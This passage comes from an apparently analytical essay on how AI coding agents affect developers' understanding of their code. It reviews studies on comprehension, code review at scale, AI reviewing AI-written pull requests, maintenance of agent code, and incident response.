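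In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used the larger and more realistic setting. They analysed 21 students working on an online shop with 234 front-end files and 13 back-end files. The students had to replace the outside service that managed the shop's users. The first task was to let customers register, which meant changing at least five files. For this task, eleven students could use the free version of ChatGPT, and ten could use only the ordinary web. The second task was similar, letting customers log in, and everyone did it without outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the relevant parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

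Comprehension scores after the first task were almost the same in the two groups, at 0.62 out of 1 without ChatGPT and 0.59 with it. Six of the eleven students with ChatGPT finished that task, as did four of the ten without it. One of the former ChatGPT users and two of the others finished the second task. With about ten people per group and widely spread scores, these results would fit a true difference in comprehension of 0.2 in either direction. Alakmeh and colleagues therefore did not find that AI reduced understanding, but they could not rule out a substantial loss.

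This experiment is easy to misreport because the abstract focuses on a comparison between students who relied on AI in different ways, not between students with and without AI. In that comparison, students whom the researchers call "AI-steered" completed tasks quickly without meaningful comprehension.

### Does it matter how people use the AI?

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted the students into three groups based on their screen recordings, chat logs, questionnaires and results. Eight AI-steered students relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change and write it, or struggled to do so themselves. Ten "understanding-gated" students first worked out the system and their plan, then used AI, if at all, only to carry out the plan. Three "self-sufficient" students needed no help. Average comprehension was 0.36 for the AI-steered students, 0.76 for the understanding-gated students and 0.73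 for the self-sufficient students.

These figures can't show that relying on AI lowers understanding. The researchers used the students' sketches and answers to form the groups, so a student who understood little was more likely to be placed among the AI-steered. Three of the eight AI-steered students had no access to AI in the first task, and the researchers inferred their reliance from signs such as disorientation and frustration. They present their groups as a description and acknowledge that prior expertise strongly affects how people rely on AI. Oertel and colleagues summarise the main result correctly, but they go a little beyond this description when they cite the experiment as suggesting that comprehension depends on how people use language models.

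They tested that idea in an unplanned analysis of their own data. They measured what share of the lines in each person's final code came from the chat model's answers, and how much of the task description the person had pasted into prompts. Participants who used more generated lines or pasted more of the description found errors more slowly. Those who did a lot of both were slower than the two separate effects would predict. Participants who rated themselves as more skilled with language models were also slower.

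Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among their agent users. Nearly 80% of the prompts copied the game's requirements more or less directly, and the 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who at least once restated a requirement in terms of the code, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, averaged 74%. Seven students who sometimes approved the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, while six who sometimes accepted edits by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file students also had more background knowledge, but the pattern held when the researchers accounted for this. They still averaged less than the chatbot users, who had written most of their code themselves.

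The smaller studies offer similar evidence. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, people who frequently checked their work understood the codebase better. Shen and Tamkin found the largest losses among people who delegated writing code. Of the 29 students who used ChatGPT in Bergh and Vassar's study, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The study did not compare what the two groups remembered.

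Participants in these experiments chose their own styles, so the styles may be a sign of understanding as much as a cause of it. A student who can name the right page element in a prompt already knows something about the code. The six agent users in the website experiment who asked for an explanation of the code had some of the lowest comprehension scores, but they more likely asked because they were confused than became confused by the explanations. To test whether a style improves understanding, an experiment would have to assign people to write technical prompts or read every edit.

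### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | AI tool | Compared with | What the researchers tested | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, mixed | Chat model | Own and unseen code | Finding errors | Worse than own, better than unseen |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Editing agent | Chatbot with generic snippets | Recall, purpose, effects of changes | Worse on three of four |
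| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | ChatGPT | Web search | Recall, at once and after 48 hours | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | AI assistance | No AI assistance | Learning a new library | Worse |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | GitHub Copilot | No Copilot | Understanding an existing codebase | No better |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | ChatGPT | Web search | Understanding an existing codebase | No clear difference |

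The two experiments without a clear difference were the smallest, so chance may explain their results. They were also the only two in which participants worked on a large body of code that neither group had written. Someone new to a codebase has to read and trace other people's files, with or without AI, and writes only a few lines. In the experiments on small new programs, the group without AI wrote nearly all the code that the test covered. AI may therefore reduce understanding more when it replaces writing than when it helps people work in code they would have had to read anyway.

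This affects how far the results apply to working teams. Fritz and colleagues found that developers had recently written or changed only about a quarter of the code they were working with, so a person who wrote all the code by hand isn't the fairest baseline for the engineers of the billing service. Even if agents removed all the understanding that comes from writing code, a team would lose it mainly for that quarter. The engineers already knew the rest through reading, reviewing and repairing it, and their understanding of that part depends on whether they still do those things.

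A stronger AI could leave developers understanding either less or more of the code. Oertel and colleagues ran a modest model on their own computer with its reasoning mode off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants had to notice the faults and prompt again, so they had some contact with the code. With a stronger model, they could have accepted the first answer. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, where ChatGPT could solve the problems outright, three students finished the hardest one in under a minute. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that better code could instead be easier to understand, because it would match what developers expect.

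Whether people expect to be tested probably also affects how much they understand. Oertel's and Balepur's teams both concealed the test of understanding, because people who expect one study the code more carefully. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, studied the effects of handing mental work to a tool more generally, and found that people who did so performed worse on an unexpected memory test. The loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming, even though they still had to use the tool. An engineer who will have to repair the agent's code has a reason to learn it, and may learn more of it than a student who won't, though she will also have more code to learn.

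### What the experiments leave out

None of the six experiments tested professionals working for months on a large system with the agents available in 2026. In the experiments described in detail here, people spent at most two and a half hours in the laboratory, and most were students. Only Balepur's team used an agent that edited files, and students worked with it in short exchanges, using about six prompts each in the first task. In the four experiments whose model versions are known, the models date from 2024 or 2025. No experiment measured what a team understands collectively, or whether anyone could give the reason for a decision such as the 24-hour wait before retrying a payment.

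A longer experiment might not find a larger gap. Krüger and colleagues' estimates suggest that developers who work on a file once lose about half their familiarity with it within weeks. If so, people who wrote code by hand might remember little more of it after half a year than people who accepted it from an agent, unless they kept returning to it. But the gap could also grow, because each change might leave the agent's users a little less able to understand the next one.

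A long experiment would also need a comparison group that works without AI, and such a group is becoming hard to find. Many students in Alakmeh and colleagues' study had built AI into their work and could not proceed without it. When such people do badly unaided, researchers can't easily tell whether they lack the skill or just miss their usual tool. Alakmeh and colleagues suggest recruiting experienced developers who learned to program before these assistants existed and still don't depend on them, and doing it soon, because there will be fewer of them each year.

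## Does reviewing agents' code keep people familiar with it?

Engineers who no longer write the code might keep much of their familiarity with it if they reviewed agents' changes as carefully as they used to review their colleagues'.

### What reviewers learned from authors

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People said they reviewed mainly to find defects, but reviews were less about defects than expected. They also spread knowledge, kept people aware of their teammates' work and produced alternative solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change is the key part of reviewing it, so a reviewer who has judged a change properly has also learned something about the system.

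Suppose an engineer on the billing service writes a rule that waits 24 hours before retrying a payment. A colleague reviewing it asks why the service doesn't retry at once, and she replies that the bank can confirm payments late. Both of them now know the reason, and her written answer stays with the pull request for others to find.

If she asks an agent for the rule and tells it about the bank, the review can go much as before. But if the agent chose the delay and she accepted it, she can't explain it to her colleague. He can ask the agent, but its answer may be a guess. They then have to work out during the review what she would once have explained, and he may be the first person to read the code closely.

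Many practitioners describe this problem. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then developed a theory by hand of how the factors people mentioned affect one another. According to the theory, when the intent behind code is missing, reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct it, miss more because they have nothing to check the code against, and lose motivation. Shallow reviews then leave the team understanding less of its code, which makes the next review shallower. The theory also includes an opposite effect: reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely. Agarwal and colleagues present these claims as hypotheses for others to test. The sources are again people who chose to write about the subject, and an AI may have written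 some of the documents.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed record of what happens to review is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company, dating from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of AI use for the 802 developers involved. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

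Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's monthly output after first use with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and one of the stricter methods gave a result that was not statistically significant. The raw average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

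The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
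| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These trends come from one company over a period when much else changed, and He and colleagues treat them as descriptive. Reviewers don't seem to have cared less about code because AI wrote it. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. Careful review stayed slow, and the company kept up by having more changes bypass it. Late in the period, it began letting some through with an AI review and automatic approval.

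The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. If comments are a fair sign of close reading, reviewers were probably learning about as much from review as before, though some comments are trivial and a silent approval can follow a careful reading. But the codebase was growing much faster. The total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of those grew roughly ninefold.

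### What flat revert rates show

The merged code didn't get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI did not revert a larger share of their work. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging one, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers were apparently just busier. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reverts and quick fixes don't capture many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that the changes labelled as AI-written may tend to be safer ones.

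Revert rates are even weaker evidence of whether developers understand the code. Developers can revert a harmful change without knowing how it works, and they have no reason to revert a change that causes no problems, even if nobody understands it. If an agent added special handling for annual customers in a dozen places, the billing engineers wouldn't revert it as long as the invoices were correct.

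The Microsoft finding makes the flat revert rates even harder to interpret. If much of the benefit of review was shared knowledge, a company that cut back on review would lose mainly knowledge, and its revert rate might hardly change. The rate would also stay flat if the engineers understood their code as well as ever. The revert-rate data include no measure of what the developers understood, so they can't separate these possibilities.

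### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

People also leave many human-written pull requests without a recorded review, so those figures are less worrying than they seem. In the projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But among reviewed pull requests, people reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones without any AI reviewer, compared with only 8.1% of the agents'. On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

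Without those instructions and messages to other automated tools, the counts come to about 1.4 human comments per agent pull request in which a person took part, compared with 2.4 per human-written one. These still include remarks like "done" and "thanks". Some instructions to an agent also require a good understanding of the code, such as telling it that mid-month upgrades need different treatment, while others, such as telling it to rerun the tests, require none. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by their wording, which can't capture this difference, and did not adjust for the size of the changes. They also stress that people can read code without leaving any record of it.

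In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 agent pull requests from the same public dataset and found that projects had merged 28.3% of them within a minute of opening. Half of these changed 68 lines or more, which is too much to study in a minute. The share merged that quickly was 42.9% for OpenAI's agent Codex, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. This gap probably reflects how people use each product. Some developers may read the change in the agent's own interface and open a pull request only when they are satisfied with it, so a quick merge doesn't show that nobody read the code.

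Dao and colleagues propose saving reviewers' attention by using a pull request's size and the files it touches to predict how much effort it will take to review. Checking the 20% with the highest predictions caught 69% of the high-effort ones, and simple changes could go through quickly. This may be a sensible way to manage a queue, but the size of a change is a poor guide to what a reviewer would learn from it. Cutting the billing service's retry wait from 24 hours to one might change a single line, but a newer engineer would hear about the bank while reviewing it.

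It is also unclear whether human review of agents' work is declining. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full histories of a set of public projects and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. They contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The studies by Duma's and Dao's teams use a dataset first published in 2025, so the carelessness they describe may have partly passed, at least in open source.

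Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests got more independent review than human-written ones if the researchers counted that developer as an independent reviewer, and less if they counted her as an author checking her own work. Either way, she learns the code she reads. But if nobody else reads it, only one person knows the change, where an author and a reviewer would once both have known it.

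Reviewers seem to look for a person who knows the code. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with review experience from 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written pull requests if the change was limited in scope, came with reasons that fitted the project and evidence beyond automated tests, and had someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. Rahman and colleagues call the lack of these things "reviewability debt", meaning work that the submitter leaves to the reviewer.

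*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a survey of 239 practitioners, quite possibly the same survey. Most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They gave more weight to the prompter's expertise and the size of the change than to the usual signs of who the author was. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for AI-written and human-written pull requests. These findings are self-reported. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

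### When an AI reviews an AI's code

An AI review can find faults, but it doesn't make anyone familiar with the code unless somebody reads it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent pull requests in public records from January 2024 to April 2026. At least one AI had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 208,145 cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

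These counts are a minimum, because the researchers included only reviews that carried a recognisable mark of an AI product. They also had no record of human reviews, so they could not tell how often a person read the code too. Duma and colleagues had records of both human and AI reviews. In the more popular projects they studied, AI agents were the only recorded reviewers of 7,625 of the 33,596 pull requests, more than a fifth.

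Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample think AI review helps people understand more of what matters, because human reviewers can concentrate on the purpose and design of a change while an AI deals with style and routine faults. Others report that engineers who review only purpose and design no longer know how the code behaves from end to end, so the theory predicts that comprehension debt grows even when they pay close attention. A reviewer who always asks about the design might keep much of what Naur called the theory of a program, but would find it hard to say what a given part of the code is for without reading it. None of these studies tested how much such a reviewer understands.

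### How much code can a person read?

Agents can also produce code faster than anyone can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner had been writing Bun since 2021, and the AI company Anthropic bought it in December 2025. For much of the work, he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, parallel agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, and Claude spent about twelve hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. The whole effort took 11 days.

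At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, an engineer reading with reasonable care would need about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 weeks of full-time work, to read 535,496 lines once. In 11 eight-hour days she would get through about 35,000 lines, less than 7% of the total. Reading the whole pull request would take longer, because it added more than a million lines. Even at five times the assumed rate, one person could not have read the code before merging it.

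Sumner didn't try to read all the code. By his own account, quoted in Willison (2026), he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' work, reading their outputs for problems and having Claude change the process when he found one. To gain confidence in the result, he relied on a test suite with a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in, and on AI reviewers that tried to find faults in each change. By 19 July, Willison had found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that the new version was already running on many computers.

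If an agent had written half a million lines of a new product this way, nobody would have understood it. A port is different because it carries over a design that people already know. Sumner reports that the Rust closely matched the original Zig. Someone who knew which part of the Zig program handled a task, and why, could probably find the corresponding Rust and give the same reasons for it. That person would keep most of the first two of Naur's three abilities, relating the program to its purpose and justifying its parts. The ability to change the program safely is less certain, since Rust has its own rules, such as those on managing memory, and the agents had to make choices that the Zig code did not settle. The million checks also came from the earlier work. A team building something new would have to write its tests while still deciding what the program should do.

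Nobody has tested how much Sumner and his colleagues still know about the code, so any estimate is a guess. Sumner is also describing a model made by his employer. Any knowledge they kept will become less useful as agents keep changing the Rust version and it becomes less like the program they remember.

At ordinary speeds the arithmetic is less extreme, but agents still increase reading by more than they increase output. At He and colleagues' company, the average developer's pull requests changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. Suppose the three billing engineers worked at those rates and wanted two people to know every change. When they wrote their own code, the author learned it by writing it and only one colleague had to read it, which took each engineer about 13 hours a month at 400 lines an hour. With agents, each engineer has to read both the changes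 she asked for and a colleague's, about 25,000 lines a month. That takes about 63 hours, roughly two-fifths of her working time. She may have those hours, since she no longer writes the code, but the company would have to accept that much of the time agents save goes into reading.

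## What happens when poorly understood code must be changed or repaired?

Code that nobody understands causes no trouble as long as it works and nobody needs to change it. If an agent added annual plans to a billing service and no engineer read the code, the trouble starts when a customer gets a wrong invoice and someone has to work out what the code does before she can safely change it. Researchers have begun collecting accounts of such cases, mostly from students and from people who build coding agents.

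### Code that blocked a later sprint

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. Teams of four to six students built an app in four two-week sprints, with features such as mood tracking, step counting and a leaderboard. They could use any AI tools, and most of those who used AI chose ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The diaries did not count towards their grades, so the students had little reason to make themselves look good.

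Some students pasted in code they did not understand, and it worked until they had to change it in a later sprint. One wrote that they then "had a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language". This is the study's clearest example of poorly understood code causing trouble later, but the student lacked general skill in the programming language rather than familiarity with this particular app.

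Students who used a chat model without access to their project often got code that did not fit their database or requirements. One wrote that AI code was hard to fit into the codebase without understanding it, so the poor fit forced students to learn something. A coding agent that edits the files directly removes most of this obstacle. The students might have understood even less with agents, though they would have had fewer mismatches to repair.

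Other errors went unnoticed until the program ran. ChatGPT gave one student a long and useless solution, and the student eventually solved the problem with help from teammates. The team's shared understanding made up for what one member did not understand, as Storey says it should.

Ahmad does not report how many students fit each pattern, and the study had no comparison group working without AI. Student teams also get stuck on code they wrote themselves. The diaries therefore show that accepted code can block later work, but not how often this happens or whether AI makes it more common.

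### Teams that knowingly put off understanding

Professionals describe the same delay, and some chose it. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). All 20 build AI agents for software engineering, and 18 also use such agents in their daily work. The researchers then surveyed 80 other practitioners about the findings.

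One interviewee said a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but were now ten or twenty thousand, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another had written no code by hand for six months and had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines. This interviewee described running the code and moving on if it worked, until it had to be reorganised and there was "no way to begin". A third knew of "a landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt the schedule left no choice.

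Lyu and colleagues call this deliberate postponement comprehension debt. Their interviewees, like Balepur's students, had noticed that they didn't understand the code, which suggests that people sometimes notice the loss. But interviewees can only report gaps they know about, so interviews are weak evidence of how many gaps go unnoticed.

When such code failed, some teams gave it back to the AI. One developer said that people could not understand the code, so they asked an agent to find and fix the bug, then ran regression tests, which check that the program still does what it did before. Another interviewee expected teams to stop preserving particular code and keep only the specifications and tests, with an agent rewriting the program from scratch when necessary.

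The paper labels the practice of returning maintenance to AI "53.9% Effective", a figure that summarises opinions rather than repair success. The survey asked people to rate twelve practices from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (essential), or answer "I don't know". The percentage is apparently the share who gave a favourable rating. It would fit 41 out of 76 people, with the other four respondents answering "I don't know". Nobody measured how many faults the agents repaired, how long the repairs lasted or what the developers understood afterwards.

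Returning maintenance to AI had the lowest rating of the twelve practices. Writing a new version from preserved specifications and tests reached 67.1%, and turning recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions for agents reached 83.8%, the highest rating. The raters build agents and might be expected to favour letting agents do the repairs, so their lukewarm rating is some evidence that the practice leaves problems behind. Whether it is still a sound policy depends largely on what the tests can catch.

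The interviews don't show that lost familiarity was the main cause of these difficulties, because the same people also complained about the code itself. One said that agents kept adding conditions to very long functions instead of reorganising them. Another had found about a thousand duplicated lines next to an old, unused version, so a reader had to understand both. The engineer who had no way to begin may have faced code that was bad as well as unfamiliar, and several interviewees were also under pressure to deliver.

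### Is the code itself hard to maintain?

If agents wrote mostly bad code, people would presumably have to repair it more often. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, checked this in 100 fairly popular GitHub projects. They took 508 files that agents had created by July 2025 and 508 that people had created in the same projects over the same period, then tracked every later commit (a recorded change) to those files until the end of January 2026.

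| | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Share that added features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Share that fixed bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Share made under an agent's name | 16.8% | 7.0% |

In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the other files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files averaged about 3.0 commits each and the others about 3.3. The difference in bug fixes was proportionally larger, at roughly 0.36 per file for the agents' files and 0.56 for the others. The bug-fix counts are approximate because the automatic classifier that sorted commits into features and fixes has a precision of about 78%.

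The low rate of repair may mean that the agents' code worked well, or that developers used agents for less important files, some of which may hardly ever run. Sawada and colleagues add that people may avoid changing code they find difficult to understand, and practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review described this avoidance. A low rate of repair is therefore weak evidence that developers understand the code, as are the flat revert rates at the company that doubled its pull requests.

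The finding that people made 83% of the commits to agents' files is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on the name attached to each commit. Like other authorship records, that name doesn't show who wrote the change or who understood it. The researchers had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because its work doesn't appear under its own name.

Other evidence suggests that AI tools do make some code worse. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier study by He, Miller and colleagues, which found that warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41% in projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. More complex code may work for a long time before the complexity causes problems, so these increases are compatible with a low rate of repair in the first six months.

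*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by giving code to developers who hadn't written it. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In late 2024, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to the other 75, who had to extend them without using AI.

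The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. The researchers measured quality partly with an automatic score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. They found no significant difference and estimated that any benefit from the AI was at most small. In the first phase, the AI users finished their task in about 31% less time at the median. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that they saved this time at the next developer's expense.

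The study has some limits. The assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat, and nobody handed an entire task to an autonomous agent. Several participants thought the tasks were too simple. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and if those with more confusing code were more likely to give up, the results would understate how difficult that code was to work with.

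Even without these limits, the experiment tests only whether code is hard for a newcomer, not how familiarity with code affects later work on it. This is the right design for finding out whether AI produces code that others can work with. But everyone in the second phase was new to the code, including those who received a handwritten solution, so the original programmers' familiarity with it had no influence on the result.

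Suppose two companies have billing services of equal quality, one written by the company's three engineers and the other by agents. A contractor new to both might need two days to add annual plans to either, so a study like this one would correctly show no difference. The engineers who wrote their own service might need two hours, while those at the other company might need two days, like the contractor, because even readable code can be unfamiliar to the people who own it.

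To measure that loss, researchers would have to ask the original developers to return to their own code. The website experiment had students extend games they had built themselves, but only minutes after building them. Agent users did about as well as the others before statistical adjustment.

### When an incident needs a person

Familiarity matters most when a system is failing and engineers have no time to study it. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Sylvain Kalache (2026), a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, argues that AI is taking away the experience engineers rely on at such moments. He welcomes tools that can examine alerts, compare them with recent releases and apply a repair during the night. But engineers also learn how their system behaves and fails by handling routine incidents. If AI resolves all of those, people will face only the incidents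 it can't resolve, with less practice.

The argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves equipment operators responsible for abnormal situations while depriving them of the routine work that prepares them. Kalache draws a comparison with airline pilots, who may never see an engine fail in flight and therefore rehearse it in simulators.

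Engineers learn a system by debugging it as well as by writing it, so an engineer whose agents repair the faults overnight would know less about her system even if every line were handwritten. Great Circle (2026) similarly describes a responder who misses a discrepancy she would have spotted if she had been troubleshooting the same service the week before.

Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while the time for complex incidents rises sharply. For example, a company might have 20 incidents a month, of which 19 are routine and take half an hour each and one is difficult and takes four hours, for an average of about 40 minutes. If AI cuts the routine ones to five minutes, and the difficult one grows to ten hours because nobody knows the system any more, the average still falls to about 35 minutes. A company that tracks only the average would conclude that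 it was getting better at repairs.

Published averages are therefore a poor test of the prediction. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, the games company Krafton reported that its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and that it had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to June. Krafton's engineer credited years of work on how the company organises its response rather than AI, which only assists the people in charge. This shows that repairs can get much faster at a company that uses AI and keeps people responsible, but we can't tell from an average whether the hardest incidents were also repaired faster.

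Kalache offers a prediction without data. His employer, Rootly, has worked with Uptime Labs on simulated incidents for training engineers, so both companies have an interest in the idea that engineers need more practice. InfoQ (2026) reports much the same argument from Uptime Labs, so it adds little independent support. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed goes further and claims that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times, using real incidents as illustrations. Incidents chosen for a talk can show that something happens, but not how often.

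The claim that AI leaves people the harder part has better support. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic who has used the company's model in real incidents, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that it is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. If the billing service began charging customers twice, an AI might blame a release from the same morning when the real cause was that the bank was confirming payments more slowly. Somebody who knows about the 24-hour wait would think of the bank at once. Newer models may already be better at this, which would make the incidents left to people rarer and even stranger.

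Finding someone who understands the code has also become harder. In Maestro's interview *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Kalache says that when a service fails, engineers usually start by looking up who wrote the faulty code and getting that person to help. This doesn't work if the named author only prompted an AI assistant.

A company's own account of an outage could be stronger evidence than any of these essays and talks, but only if it showed that someone let the fault through, or that the repair took longer, because nobody responsible understood the code. Showing that AI wrote the faulty code would not be enough, since people also merge faulty code they wrote themselves, and an engineer who understands an agent's mistake can reverse it in minutes.

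### A survey from a company that sells debugging tools

Engineering managers report trouble understanding and repairing code, though the best-known recent figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the results. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, which sells tools that record a program's execution so that engineers and coding agents can trace failures to their causes. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) summarises the survey as finding that coding agents have sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance.

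In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Undo co-founder Greg Law cites figures that may come from the same survey: 79% of engineering leaders say their release cycles are no faster, and nine in ten say understanding and debugging code takes longer in complex codebases. The second figure compares complex code with simpler code, and would probably have been just as high before agents existed. The first could be due to lost understanding, but also to slow approvals, customers who don't want more frequent releases, or agents that save less time than people hoped.

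A commissioned survey may still be accurate, and the complaint about a bottleneck in understanding agrees with what Lyu and colleagues heard in interviews. But managers' impressions of where time goes are weak evidence about why it goes there. An engineer may spend three days on a fault because they no longer know the system well, or because the fault would take that long even for someone who did.

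### Lost familiarity, poor code, haste or staff cuts?

Several causes of longer outages tend to occur together. The summary of the conference talk *From Vibes to Outages* (Kalache, 2025) lists tests that repeat the mistakes of the code they check, more incidents because companies release more changes, large releases that are hard to debug, developers who know less of their own code, and smaller reliability teams. Any one of these could lengthen a company's outages, and a company that adopts agents to cut costs may have all of them in the same year.

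Poor code quality is the easiest explanation to separate from the others, because it should trouble newcomers as much as owners. Borg and colleagues' result makes it a less likely explanation for code from the assistants of 2024, but provides little evidence about agents that write thousands of lines at a time. The interviews with people who build agents suggest that agent-written code has problems of its own.

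Haste is harder to rule out as a cause. The company that He and colleagues studied introduced unlimited AI tools and ordered engineers to double their output at the same time. Engineers under such an order might also neglect to understand their colleagues' handwritten code. In some cases that Lyu's interviewees described, people plainly skipped understanding the code to meet a deadline, and agents made this easier because the code ran without anyone having to understand it. In those cases, the loss required both haste and AI.

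Staff cuts remove familiarity with code regardless of who wrote it, as Naur argued about programs whose teams had dissolved. None of the field studies here compares teams that lost people with teams that kept them, so they cannot show how much of the trouble departures caused.

Companies could use their own incident records to test whether lost familiarity slows repairs. For each fault, they could record whether an agent wrote the code, whether the engineer who accepted it still works there, and how long that engineer and someone new to the system each took to find the cause. If lost familiarity is the problem, the engineers who accepted the code should be much faster than newcomers on handwritten code but only slightly faster on agent-written code of similar size and complexity. If the agent-written code is just bad, both groups will be slow to find faults in it.

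## Does an in-house overseer become an outside reviewer?

If the engineers who accepted an agent's code find its faults hardly faster than a newcomer would, they work like outside reviewers. Taken literally, this means the company with the billing service could replace its three engineers with competent contractors and still check the agents just as well. Naur, by contrast, argued that programmers in general are not easily replaceable, because they hold the theory of the program. He thought a company should give them permanent positions, with a status like that of engineers or lawyers. His argument covers only programmers who have that theory.

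An engineer who has directed agents for six months probably still has part of her understanding of the codebase. The three abilities Naur listed draw on different kinds of knowledge, so she is unlikely to lose them at the same rate.

### Relating the code to the business

Naur thought that relating a program to the activities it serves takes more than knowledge of the program, because only someone who also understands the wider world can decide which parts of it matter to the program.

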